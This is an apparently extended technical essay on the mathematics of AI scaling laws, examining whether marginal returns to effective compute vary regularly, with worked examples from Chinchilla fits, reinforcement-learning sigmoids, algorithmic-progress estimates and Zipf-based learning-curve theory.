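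The theorem requires the curve to be absolutely continuous, which means that its total change over any collection of separate intervals becomes as small as one likes when the combined length of the intervals is small enough. Equivalently, integrating the curve's slope recovers the curve. A staircase fails because its whole drop occurs within arbitrarily short intervals. Ordinary continuity is not enough, since Georg Cantor's "devil's staircase" is continuous but has zero slope almost everywhere. The preprint's other condition, continuity with a finite left derivative, is enough for a nonincreasing curve if it holds at every point.

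Risk as a function of sample size is defined only for whole numbers of examples, but joining the points with straight lines gives an absolutely continuous curve. Averaging over many training sets also smooths out drops that occur at different sample sizes, although Yan and colleagues still found sudden improvements in the averaged curves of small neural networks. The slope can still be integrated across a steep but continuous fall, though an endless series of such falls could prevent it from varying regularly.

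### Curves that fall too fast

Exponential curves satisfy the first two parts of the assumption and fail the third. Novikov describes a simple way in which they arise. A learner meets one situation at a time and masters each kind the first time it comes up. If situation k has probability p_k, the chance that the learner has not yet mastered the next situation after n encounters is

e(n) = Σ p_k·(1 − p_k)^n.

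If there are K equally common situations, this is (1 − 1/K)^n, or approximately e^(−n/K). For K = 1,000, the learner fails 37% of the time after 1,000 encounters and 0.0045% of the time after 10,000. That tenfold increase in n multiplies the error by about 0.0001, and the next tenfold increase multiplies it by about 10^(−39). For a regularly varying curve, these factors would approach a positive number. Here they tend to zero, and so do the corresponding factors for the marginal return. The local exponent is about n/K, which grows without limit, so no finite ρ describes the curve.

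In this model, the learning curve for any finite list of situations eventually becomes exponential, even if their frequencies differ widely. Once the learner has mastered the more common situations, almost all the remaining error comes from the rarest ones, and it falls at the rate at which they occur. Regular variation therefore requires infinitely many situations, with ever lower frequencies.

### Waves on a logarithmic axis

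However, an endless supply of situations to learn is not enough to satisfy the assumption. Suppose each situation, or skill, is ten times rarer than the last, with probabilities 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and so on. The learner then masters the skills one after another, each at roughly ten times the sample size of the one before, and the error falls quickly while the learner is picking up a skill and more slowly in between.

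Multiplying the error by n shows the size of the effect. For large n, (1 − p_k)^n is close to e^(−n·p_k), so n·e(n) is approximately the sum of x·e^(−x) over x = 9n/10, 9n/100, 9n/1,000 and so on. Increasing n tenfold shifts this list by one place, so the sum repeats with every factor of ten. Its average over a cycle is 1/ln 10, or 0.434, and it varies between 0.384 and 0.483. The excess risk therefore ranges from 11.6% below the trend 0.434/n to 11.2% above it, and these percentage swings do not shrink as n grows.

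This rules out a limiting ratio. Going from n = 1,470 to 4,660 reduces the error to 25% of its previous value, while going from 4,660 to 14,700, also an increase of about 3.2 times, reduces it only to 40%. The waves are larger in the marginal return, which swings by about a third on either side of its trend. Increasing n by a factor of 3.2 multiplies the marginal return by between 0.05 and 0.20, depending on the starting point, compared with 0.10 for a learning curve exactly proportional to 1/n. The local exponent moves between 0.69 and 1.32. Yet a researcher who trained models on datasets each ten times larger than the last would see a perfect power law with ρ = 1.

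The practical effect of this depends on how far apart the skills are in frequency. If each skill is only twice as rare as the last, the swings in excess risk shrink to about 0.001%, which still breaks the assumption but is too small to measure. If the frequencies fall as a power of rank, the swings vanish in the limit. Such frequencies are one proposed source of power-law learning curves.

### The sigmoid for reinforcement learning

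Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at a task and rewards the successful ones. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained language models in this way on mathematics problems and measured the share of held-out problems they solved. They describe this pass rate, R, as a function of the computation C spent on reinforcement learning:

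R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain, and B sets the steepness. Plotted against log C, the curve is S-shaped, with progress slow at first, then fast, then slow again.

An S-shape may look incompatible with a power law, but only the last part of the curve matters here. If we take the share of failures as the expected risk, the floor is 1 − A and the excess risk is the remaining gap to the ceiling,

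A − R(C) = (A − R₀)/(1 + (C/C_mid)^B).

When C is much larger than C_mid, the 1 in the denominator is negligible and the gap is close to (A − R₀)·(C_mid/C)^B. Khatri and colleagues make the same approximation in an appendix. The excess and the slope both vary regularly, with ρ = B. The curve therefore satisfies the assumption, although ρ exceeds the preprint's upper limit if B > 1. The local exponent is B/2 at C_mid and rises towards B as C increases.

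This depends on the logarithmic axis. The classical logistic curve, which is S-shaped in C itself, approaches its ceiling exponentially and fails the assumption.

The two formulas agree at high compute, but they can give very different estimates when fitted to the available data. In their largest run, Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, and its pass rate levelled off near 0.65. A sigmoid fitted to the data between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 0.645. A pure power law fitted to the same data gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean that the model eventually solves every problem. Leaving out the data below 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the power law's estimate to 0.74. Fitting a power law too early can therefore give the wrong ceiling, even if the curve does eventually follow one.

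Most training runs stop well before the curve levels off. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the sigmoid with a simpler law in which the pass rate rises in proportion to log C, and finds that each accounts for more than 99% of the variation, on average, over the observed range. The simpler law has a marginal return proportional to 1/C, which is the case with ρ = 0 and an infinite total gain, so the law cannot hold forever. Data from the range that most developers reach are therefore not enough to tell a curve that satisfies the assumption from one that is impossible in the long run.

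These curves also assume a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems, which the model goes through several times. The ceiling also depends on the training method. In one comparison, Khatri and colleagues raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 by computing the model's last layer with greater numerical precision. A developer who keeps making such changes moves from one curve to another, so the index of any single curve does not describe the overall progress.

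### Exponential, linear or arbitrarily slow

*A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) studies how fast a learning curve can be guaranteed to fall in yes-or-no classification. It assumes that a given set of candidate rules includes some with error zero or arbitrarily close to zero. A rate is achievable if a single learning algorithm attains it on every distribution that meets this assumption, up to constants that can depend on the distribution. The paper proves that, apart from trivial cases, the best achievable rate is always e^(−n), 1/n, or arbitrarily slow.

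Threshold rules, which output "yes" when an input is at least t, illustrate the first two possibilities. If the inputs and thresholds are whole numbers, the learner makes no more errors once it has seen the examples on either side of t, and the chance that it has not yet seen them falls exponentially. If the inputs and thresholds are real numbers, new inputs can always fall closer to t than any the learner has seen, and the best rate is 1/n. The third possibility occurs when the set contains every rule (subject to a technical condition). The error still tends to zero, but for any rate, however slow, some distribution keeps the error above that rate at infinitely many sample sizes.

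*A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) drops the requirement that some rule be nearly perfect and measures the excess error over the best rule in the set. Four rates are then possible. The new ones are "near-exponential", which covers anything slower than e^(−n) by an arbitrarily small margin in the exponent, and "super-root", which is faster than 1/√n by no guaranteed amount.

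| Setting | Best achievable rate | Can a curve with this guarantee satisfy the assumption? |
|---|---|---|
| Some rule is nearly perfect | e^(−n) | No |
| | 1/n | Yes, with ρ = 1 |
| | Arbitrarily slow | Yes, with any ρ from 0 to 1 |
| No restriction | e^(−n) | No |
| | Near-exponential | No |
| | Super-root | Yes, with ρ from 0.5 to 1 |
| | Arbitrarily slow | Yes, with any ρ from 0 to 1 |

The answers in the last column follow from comparing each rate with a power of n. An exponential or near-exponential guarantee pushes the excess below every power of n, which is impossible for finite ρ. A guarantee of 1/n requires ρ to be at least 1, and the preprint restricts ρ to at most 1.

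"Yes" in the table means only that such a curve is possible. The trichotomy cannot establish that any particular curve varies regularly, because its rates are only bounds. The definition of Bousquet and colleagues requires the matching lower bound to hold only for some distribution and only at infinitely many sample sizes. On an easier distribution, the same learner's curve may fall exponentially. Even a curve that always stays between two multiples of 1/n can oscillate forever, as happens when each skill is ten times rarer than the last.

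This classification limits where slow power laws can come from. Suppose that some rule in the set is nearly perfect and the learner uses an optimal algorithm. If the learner's error falls only as n^(−0.15), the set of rules must be in the arbitrarily slow category, since the other two categories guarantee 1/n or better. In that category, the set of rules does not determine the exponent, so any regularity in the curve has to come from the distribution of cases or from the learning algorithm.

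## How data, computation and algorithms are combined into effective compute

Most of the learning curves in the previous section had the number of training examples on the horizontal axis, which anyone can count. To measure effective compute, a developer must combine the size of the dataset, the amount of computation and the quality of the algorithms into one number, and the value of the index ρ depends on how the developer combines them.

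### The product in the preprint

Jafari and colleagues write effective effort, up to bounded factors, as

Z = C^α · D^β · η^γ,

where C is computation, D is data and η is the efficiency of the algorithms. The exponents α, β and γ are zero or positive. Each one gives the percentage by which Z rises when its input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. If α = 0.5, for instance, four times the computation doubles Z. Efficiency depends on how capable existing AI systems are, which is how the preprint represents systems that help to improve their successors.

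The preprint's description of Z also mentions energy, and a later equation gives energy its own exponent, but the formula leaves it out. Including both energy and computation risks counting the same thing twice. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) treats computation as energy multiplied by the efficiency with which hardware and software convert it. On this account, a more efficient chip produces more C from the same energy but doesn't change how a given C affects the loss.

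A more serious problem with a product is that any input with a positive exponent can make up for a shortage of any other. If the dataset never grows, Z still rises without limit as C rises, so expected risk falls all the way to its floor. A developer with a thousand books could match any competitor by computing for long enough. The standard formula for language models does not allow this.

### The additive law

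That formula comes from the 2022 paper *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, and researchers usually name it after Chinchilla, the model that the paper introduced. It is a sum:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is the floor (ℓ∞ in the earlier notation), and A, B, a and b are positive constants. The term A/N^a is the extra loss from limited model size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. With D fixed, the loss cannot fall below E + B/D^b, however large the model.

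Computation enters as a cost. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C = 6ND, and a developer with a fixed budget must choose between a larger model and more data. Suppose the developer increases N by 1% and reduces D by 1%, which leaves C almost unchanged. The first term then falls by about a% of its value and the second rises by about b% of its value. At the best allocation the two changes cancel, so

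a·A/N^a = b·B/D^b.

The two terms therefore keep a fixed ratio as the budget grows, which means that N^a and D^b must grow in proportion. Since the product ND is proportional to C, it follows that N grows as C^(b/(a+b)) and D as C^(a/(a+b)). Putting these back into the formula gives

L = E + K·C^(−ab/(a+b)),

where K is a constant. This is the compute-optimal curve, and its index with respect to C is ab/(a+b).

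In the original fit, which other researchers later corrected, a was 0.34 and b was 0.28, so the index is 0.154. The index is lower than both a and b because the developer has to reduce two terms, and each reduction takes more computation. Halving the first term takes 7.7 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes 11.9 times as many tokens. Halving the whole excess therefore takes about 91 times as much computation.

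### One formula, several indices

The index of 0.154 applies only if the developer keeps the model and the dataset in the best proportion. With the original constants (E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7), the best dataset for a model with one billion parameters has about 44 billion tokens. Training then takes 2.6×10²⁰ operations and gives a loss of 2.474. From there, the developer could use more computation in several ways.

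| What grows | Index | Floor | Loss at 100 times the compute | Loss at 10,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 0.28 | 2.044 | 2.162 | 2.077 |
| Parameters only | 0.34 | 2.120 | 2.194 | 2.135 |
| Both, in the best proportion | 0.154 | 1.690 | 2.076 | 1.881 |

All three curves satisfy the assumption of regularly varying marginal returns. But ranking them by index would reverse their correct order, because the curves with higher indices fall quickly towards higher risk floors. Growing the dataset alone takes a 10,000-fold increase in computation to match what balanced growth achieves with a 100-fold increase.

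The index can also differ between paths that share a floor. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra computation into larger models, with N growing as C^0.73 and D only as C^0.27. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under the Chinchilla formula, a developer who follows this advice would see the parameter term fall as C^(−0.248) and the data term only as C^(−0.076). The slower term determines the index, which is therefore 0.076, half of what balanced growth would give. In general, if N grows as C^s, with s between 0 and 1, the index is the smaller of a·s and b·(1−s). It is largest when these are equal, which happens at the compute-optimal allocation.

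Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at the scale of 2023, which they put at 1.3×10²² operations, following the older advice took only about 3.7 times as much computation as a balanced run would have needed to reach the same loss. But this factor eventually grows roughly as the square root of C, so the older advice wastes much more computation at larger scales.

An index therefore describes a learner together with a plan for allocating resources to it. Anyone who reports an index for "Transformers" or "language models" should also say what grew and what stayed fixed.

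### Why a product cannot replace the sum

The preprint treats expected risk as a function ℓ(Z), so any two training runs with the same Z must have the same expected risk. Under the product formula, combinations of N and D with the same Z lie on a straight line on log-log axes. Under the additive law, combinations with the same loss lie on a bent curve, because reaching a given loss requires a minimum amount of each input. The choice of ℓ changes the loss assigned to each line but not its shape, so the two formulas can agree only approximately, over a limited range.

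One solution is to define Z as the computation that a balanced run would need to reach the same loss. Every training run then has a well-defined Z, and ℓ(Z) is the compute-optimal curve by construction. Gundlach and colleagues give the necessary formula for the original constants:

Z = 5.4×10¹⁹/(L − 1.69)^6.5.

As data increases, Z for the model with one billion parameters would level off at about 180 times its starting value. Under the preprint's product, Z would instead grow without limit for any positive β.

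The product is still reasonable for small changes, but near the balanced path it gives a β close to zero, which is surprising. C already includes the work of processing the data, so more data at the same C means a smaller model. At the best allocation, a small swap of this kind leaves the loss unchanged, so data has no separate effect and β is zero. β is positive when a developer has too little data for the budget. It would be negative for a developer who trains a small model on more data than the optimum, perhaps to make it cheaper to run, but the preprint excludes negative values.

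### Units, and what losses can reveal

Even if everyone agrees on a spending path, the value of ρ depends on the convention used to define Z. Suppose excess risk falls as C^(−0.15). We can describe this by setting Z = C and ρ = 0.15, Z = C² and ρ = 0.075, or Z = √C and ρ = 0.3. All three give the same loss for every training run.

In general, replacing z by z^k, for any positive k, changes ρ to ρ/k and α to kα, so the product ρα stays the same. The products ρβ and ργ don't change either. Loss measurements can determine these products but cannot separate ρ from the exponents inside Z. (Ordinary changes of unit are harmless here. Counting computation in trillions of operations only multiplies z by a constant, which leaves ρ as it was.)

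The preprint's requirement that ρ lie between 0 and 1 therefore means little until someone fixes k. A curve with ρ = 2 violates it, but the same curve plotted against z² has ρ = 1 and satisfies it. Changing k preserves only the broad categories. An index of zero remains zero, a positive index remains positive, and a curve that falls exponentially still falls faster than every power.

Jafari and colleagues claim that α, β, γ and ρ are all "identifiable from observational series". They propose estimating α by measuring how the growth rate of capability responds to computation with capability, data and energy held fixed. But their estimate of ρ uses the marginal return per unit of z, and calculating z requires α. The preprint fixes k in its growth equations by making capability grow roughly in proportion to Z, but a table of losses does not reflect that choice. Using ρ from a published scaling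 law in those equations also requires an α measured on the same scale.

Algorithmic efficiency, η, adds a second ambiguity of the same kind. Nobody observes η directly, and replacing it with its square root while doubling γ leaves Z unchanged.

Problems like this are common when researchers measure something they cannot observe, and they usually solve them by picking a reference. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places AI models and benchmarks on one scale of capability and difficulty. Dividing every capability and difficulty by the same number, and multiplying every benchmark's steepness by that number, would leave the fit equally good. The paper removes this ambiguity by setting the steepness of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 1.

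The simplest convention for effective compute is α = 1. Then Z is an amount of computation done with some reference method, and ρ is the exponent that scaling studies report.

### The algorithmic multiplier

Under this convention, better algorithms count as extra computation. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, defines effective FLOP as the number of physical operations that would be needed to reach a given performance if algorithms had not improved. If a new method halves the computation needed, its multiplier is 2, and a run of 10²⁴ operations using it counts as 2×10²⁴. Forecasters like this measure because it lets them multiply spending, hardware performance and algorithmic progress into a single trend. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, for example, estimates that effective compute has recently grown around 15-fold a year.

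If Z is the computation that the reference method would need to reach the same risk, then ℓ(Z) is the reference method's own learning curve. As algorithms improve, Z grows far beyond any scale at which anyone has run that method. The assumption about the far end of the curve then becomes a claim about how an outdated method would behave with far more computation than anyone will ever give it.

A single multiplier works only if the old and new methods have the same exponent. Suppose both methods have the same floor, the old method's excess risk is C^(−0.05) and the new one's is C^(−0.06), with units chosen so that the two excess risks are equal at C = 1. To match a run of the new method with computation C, the old method needs C^(0.06/0.05), or C^1.2. The multiplier is therefore C^0.2, which is about 6 at C = 10⁴ and about 40 at C = 10⁸. Below C = 1, the multiplier is less than 1, so a researcher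 who tested only small models would conclude that the new method is worse.

If the exponents are p for the old method and q for the new one, the multiplier is proportional to C^(q/p − 1), which is constant only when p = q. If the old method also has a higher risk floor, the multiplier becomes infinite once the new method's risk reaches that floor, because no amount of computation lets the old method match it.

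The formula for the multiplier also depends on whether C is the old method's computation or the new one's. Gundlach and colleagues use the old method's, which makes the multiplier C^(1/6) in this example, or about 22 at C = 10⁸. Both definitions give the same multiplier for any matched pair of runs. For example, the new method at 10⁸ equals the old one at 10^9.6, and the multiplier for that pair is 40 under either definition. But "the multiplier at 10⁸" refers to a different pair under each definition, because 10⁸ is the new method's computation in one and the old method's in the other.

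In the preprint's formula, the factor η^γ is the same for every C, so it can represent only improvements with a constant multiplier. The new method in the example has Z = C^1.2, which raises α from 1 to 1.2, but the preprint treats α as fixed.

Gundlach and colleagues found different exponents for two real methods. They trained LSTMs, a type of network common in language modelling before 2017, and Transformers, the type used in today's language models, with between 1.6 and 29 million parameters. With the floor set at 1.9 nats, excess loss fell with computation as C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and C^(−0.093) for Transformers. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a Transformer to reach an excess loss of 3.4 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 nats.

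Most of the other changes they tested had nearly the same effect at every scale. A Transformer with several components put back to roughly their 2017 versions had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093. The constant multiplier may therefore be adequate for many small improvements but not for the largest one. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had earlier summarised the Transformer's advantage in one number, estimating it at 7.2 times, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7.

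The efficiency gains from separate improvements may not multiply either. In the same experiments, a modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, whereas the product of the individual gains was 21.7. Some improvements presumably solve the same problem, so a developer who already has one gains less from adding another.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Estimates of the multiplier's annual growth range from about 2-fold to 60-fold. They are based on different data and, to some extent, measure different things.

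| Source | What it measures | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Fall in the pre-training compute needed for a given performance | 2012–2023 | About 3 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Rise in benchmark capability that extra compute does not explain | Frontier models up to 2025 | 6 times (range 1 to 50) |
| MIRI | Fall in the least training compute that reaches a fixed benchmark score | 2023–2025 | 16 or 60 times |
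| Gundlach and colleagues | Gains in pre-training loss, extrapolated to the largest models | 2012–2023 | 2.1 times |

Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability number per model. They assumed that capability equals k·log F + b, where F is training computation and b is the quality of the algorithms. Models in the same family share a training recipe, so b is constant within a family and the slope of capability against log F is k. Averaging the slopes for LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 gave k = 0.168. With this value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Each year of better algorithms therefore raised capability as much as multiplying training computation by exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

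The result is very sensitive to the slope k. The slopes from the first two families give growth factors of about 5 and 4 a year, and the slope from LLaMA 3.1 gives about 20. With a lower slope, computation accounts for less of the rise in capability, so more of it is attributed to algorithms. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to leave it out. They also assume that k is constant, which is equivalent to the condition of equal exponents, but say they lack the data to test this.

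The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that works on risks from advanced AI, used a more direct method the same month. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes a series of thresholds on an index of ten benchmarks. For each threshold, it fits a line through the models that reached it with less training computation than any earlier model. The median slope corresponds to a 16-fold improvement a year, and a subjectively weighted mean to about 60-fold. The post's overall forecast for the following year was a 20-fold improvement, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

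This measures how quickly others can reproduce an existing capability with little computation. A follower can train on text produced by a stronger model, and knows from the start that the goal is achievable. Newer models may also reason at length before answering, which raises their scores and the computation needed to run them without adding much to the training computation that MIRI counts. None of this shows how much further a leading developer could get with the same computation, which is what Z should represent in a model of self-improvement.

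The difference in method explains much of the gap. In an appendix, Ho and colleagues tried almost the same direct approach and got a median of about 10× a year, with a range of 2× to 400×. They considered it less reliable than their main method because they had little data for it. The individual slopes in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* are even more scattered, from about 2× to 30,000× a year. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on both the benchmark paper and a critique of the MIRI post, took this scatter as a sign that the method is unreliable. He also pointed out that developers may tune later models to the benchmarks. His first objection was that two unusually expensive models were driving the result, but leaving them out lowered the mean only to 44× and left the median at 16×. He agreed that 3× a year is too low for this kind of catch-up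 progress.

Gundlach and colleagues took a third approach and tried to reconstruct the historical gains from known inventions. They extrapolated their small experiments to 2023 levels of computation and estimated a total gain of 3,360 times since 2012, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gain they estimated comes from two changes whose benefit grows with scale: the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and the move to balanced growth of models and data. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain might be only about 20 times.

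The extrapolation extends roughly five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments and is very sensitive to the exponents. Changing the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, gives totals of 485 and 35,860. Better tuning of the LSTMs could also narrow the gap. I therefore have more confidence in the finding that gains can depend on scale than in the figure of 3,360.

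If gains depend on scale, the multiplier can grow without any new invention. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers trained with ever more computation. All have the same "mixture of experts" design, which uses only part of the network for each token. Their multiplier grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2 relative to ordinary Transformers. An annual rate of algorithmic progress is therefore incomplete without a reference method. This effect cannot explain the high figures from MIRI, though, because the MIRI data start in 2023, when Transformers were already standard.

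The word "algorithmic" may also be inaccurate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gains may come from better data. If a developer replaces poor text with the same number of tokens of good text, the loss falls. Since D measures only the number of tokens, the improvement is counted in η, although it came from the data.

These disagreements affect any index estimated from progress over time. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.1 times a year in the training computation of notable models. Suppose excess risk falls by 30% a year. If better algorithms multiply effective compute by a further 3 each year, it grows about 12-fold a year and ρ is 0.14. If they multiply it by a further 16, it grows about 66-fold and ρ is 0.085. Both cases fit the past equally well but give different forecasts. If physical computation stopped growing and algorithms kept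 improving at the same rate, excess risk would fall by 14% a year in the first case and 21% in the second. If the algorithmic gains come mostly from using better methods at ever larger scale, algorithmic improvement would also slow, and both figures would be too high.

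## Why marginal returns might vary regularly

A convention for effective compute specifies how to measure the index ρ, but it doesn't explain why marginal returns would vary regularly. Machine learning theorists have proposed several explanations, nearly all for curves that plot risk against the number of training examples, n. Most assume that there is always something rarer or finer left to learn, and that the amount left shrinks in a regular way.

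### Rare patterns

The simplest theory concerns a learner that only memorises. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, describes a classifier that stores every pattern it has seen together with the right answer, and is wrong whenever a pattern is new. This is the same model as Novikov's learner, so the expected error is again

e(n) = Σ p_k·(1 − p_k)^n,

where p_k is the frequency of pattern k. Hutter's main case is one in which the frequencies fall as a power of rank, p_k = c·k^(−(1+b)), where b is positive and the constant c makes the frequencies add up to 1. Linguists call this kind of relationship Zipf's law, because word frequencies roughly follow it.

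A rough argument gives the exponent. A pattern with frequency p turns up about np times in n examples, so the learner has probably seen the patterns with frequencies well above 1/n and missed those well below it. The boundary is the rank k* at which the frequency c·k^(−(1+b)) equals 1/n, so k* = (cn)^(1/(1+b)). The error is roughly the total frequency of the patterns beyond k*, or about (c/b)·k*^(−b). Substituting for k* gives an error proportional to n^(−b/(1+b)).

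In reality the boundary is blurred, because luck decides whether a pattern with a frequency near 1/n has turned up yet. Replacing the sum with an integral takes care of this and also gives the constant:

e(n) ≈ c^(1/(1+b))/(1+b)·Γ(b/(1+b))·n^(−b/(1+b)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

| Pattern frequencies | Index | Error at n = 1,000 | Error at n = 1,000,000 | Data needed to halve the error |
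|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zipf, b = 0.1 | 0.091 | 60% | 32% | 2,048 times as much |
| Zipf, b = 1 | 0.5 | 2.2% | 0.07% | 4 times as much |
| 1,000 equally common patterns | None | 37% | Practically zero | 693 more examples |

(Hutter's constants, 1.177 for b = 0.1 and 0.886 for b = 1, are slightly higher than the ones behind this table because he normalises the frequencies with an integral instead of a sum.)

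When b = 0.1, very rare patterns make up so much of the total frequency that a thousand times as much data doesn't quite halve the error. If all patterns were equally common, the error would fall exponentially, and each halving would take a fixed number of extra examples.

The model also explains why the index might not exceed 1. Suppose infinitely many patterns have a positive frequency. When n is close to 1/p_k, pattern k alone contributes about 0.37·p_k, or 0.37/n, to the error. The error is therefore at least about 0.37/n at infinitely many sample sizes, so it cannot fall as any power faster than 1/n. This would be one justification for the preprint's cap on ρ, at least for a curve over sample size.

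### From frequencies to the slope

The frequencies do not have to follow an exact power law. Let N(x) be the number of patterns with frequency at least x. Under Zipf's law, N(x) is about (c/x)^(1/(1+b)). A weaker condition is that N varies regularly as x falls to zero, which means that N(x/λ)/N(x) → λ^a for every positive λ, where a is between 0 and 1. Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman (2007), in *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes*, credit this approach to Samuel Karlin, who published the first systematic study of throwing balls into infinitely many boxes in 1967. Here a box is a pattern and a ball is a training example.

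Like Gnedin and colleagues, we can simplify the calculation by letting examples arrive at random times, one per unit of time on average. The learner has then missed pattern k up to time t with probability e^(−t·p_k), independently of the other patterns. The expected error and its downward slope are

e(t) = Σ p_k·e^(−t·p_k) and m(t) = Σ p_k²·e^(−t·p_k).

Integrating by parts turns the second sum into an integral over N. Measuring frequencies in units of 1/t, so that x = u/t, then gives

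m(t) = t^(−2)·∫ N(u/t)·(2u − u²)·e^(−u) du, with u running from 0 to t.

For large t, regular variation lets us replace N(u/t) with u^(−a)·N(1/t), and the Potter bounds justify doing this inside the integral. What remains of the integral is the number a·Γ(2 − a), so

m(t) ~ a·Γ(2 − a)·t^(−2)·N(1/t).

Since N(1/t) varies regularly with power a, the marginal return varies regularly with power a − 2. Setting a − 2 equal to −ρ − 1 gives ρ = 1 − a. Under Zipf's law, a = 1/(1+b), so ρ = b/(1+b), as before.

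The preprint's assumption about the slope, with an index strictly between 0 and 1, thus follows from a condition on the data. The frequencies may depart from a power law by any slowly varying factor, such as a logarithm. Marginal returns also diminish steadily in this model, because every term in the sum for m(t) shrinks as t grows. A researcher who accepts the model can therefore draw conclusions about the slope from measured errors, which is not possible for falling curves in general.

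The ends of the range, a = 1 and a = 0, need separate treatment. Frequencies proportional to 1/(k·(log k)²) have a = 1, and the error falls only as 1/log n, so ρ = 0. Frequencies that shrink by a constant factor from each pattern to the next have a = 0. The formula would then give ρ = 1, but the curve keeps its log-periodic waves, so the marginal return does not vary regularly.

The condition on N is also hard to check for the rare patterns that determine how the curve continues. A researcher with n examples can count patterns only down to a frequency of about 1/n, because most patterns much rarer than that have not appeared in the data.

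### From word counts to the loss of a language model

Language models need a longer argument because they do not memorise isolated patterns. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, builds one from four laws. The first is Zipf's law, which describes word frequencies. Under the second, Heaps' law, the number of distinct words in a text of t words grows as t^a. The third, Hilberg's hypothesis, is about entropy, which measures how unpredictable a text is to an ideal predictor. Under this hypothesis, the entropy of t words is h·t plus a term that grows as t^a, where h is the unpredictability per word that remains however much earlier text the predictor has seen. The fourth is the power law for a model's loss.

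Dębowski illustrates the chain with an artificial source of text called the Santa Fe process. Each token consists of a number k and a bit, and the bit for a given k is always the same. A token is like a statement that fact 17 is true, or that fact 40 is false. A reader cannot predict the bit the first time fact 17 comes up, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the reader can predict it perfectly from then on. The excess loss on the next token is therefore 0.69 times the probability that its number is new. If the numbers are independent draws from a Zipf distribution, this is the rare-pattern curve in different units. Dębowski notes that Hutter rediscovered the same process.

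The difficult step is getting from totals to marginal gains. Heaps' law and Hilberg's hypothesis describe how much has accumulated after t words, while a model's loss depends on how much is new in the words that come next. If we know only that the number of distinct words stays between 0.9·t^0.8 and 1.1·t^0.8, the text could get 28% longer without adding a new word. Dębowski therefore proves "differential" versions, which bound the number of new words per token in the passage that follows the first t tokens. For independent draws, this number lies between constant multiples of t^(−(1−a)), provided the passage is not much longer than the text before it.

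In real text, a word that has just appeared is likely to appear again soon, so draws are not independent. Dębowski's lower bound accounts for this with a parameter δ, which is 1 for independent draws and smaller for more repetitive text. The power becomes −(1−a)/δ, so with a = 0.8 and δ = 0.5, the guaranteed rate of new words falls as t^(−0.4) instead of t^(−0.2). The upper bound covers only independent draws.

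The final theorem is a lower bound on the loss. Under conditions on the model's size and computation, it implies that excess loss cannot fall faster than t^(−(1−a)) on the least favourable later passage. The theorem does not show that any model attains this bound, so it establishes only half of the abstract's claim that the scaling law is a consequence of Zipf's law. Dębowski concedes that the condition on computation, which he expresses in terms of entropy, is fragile.

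The chain doesn't establish regular variation either, because it starts from bounds that hold only up to constants. Dębowski's version of Zipf's law allows any frequencies between two multiples of the same power. Suppose 9 patterns have a frequency of 0.1 each, the next 90 are a hundred times rarer, the next 900 a hundred times rarer again, and so on. The frequency of the kth most common pattern always lies between 0.1·k^(−2) and 10·k^(−2), but the error swings between 35% below its trend and 33% above it, once for every hundredfold increase in n. These swings don't shrink as n grows.

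The estimates so far do not match well. Dębowski cites an estimate of about 0.8 for a, which other researchers obtained by running a compression program on large collections of text. This would limit the data exponent to 0.2, but the original Chinchilla fit gave 0.28. The true value of a may be lower, since a compression program could learn more slowly than an ideal predictor. If it is not, language models or their training data must violate one of the theorem's conditions.

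### Limits other than data

*Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) extends the rare-pattern theory to other resources. It expresses the excess loss as Σ p_k·q_k, where q_k is the share of the error on pattern k that remains. Training removes most of the error on common patterns before it affects the rare ones, so there is a frontier k* between the patterns the model has learned and those it has not. With Zipf frequencies, the excess loss is proportional to k*^(−b), so each resource's effect on the loss depends only on how far it moves the frontier.

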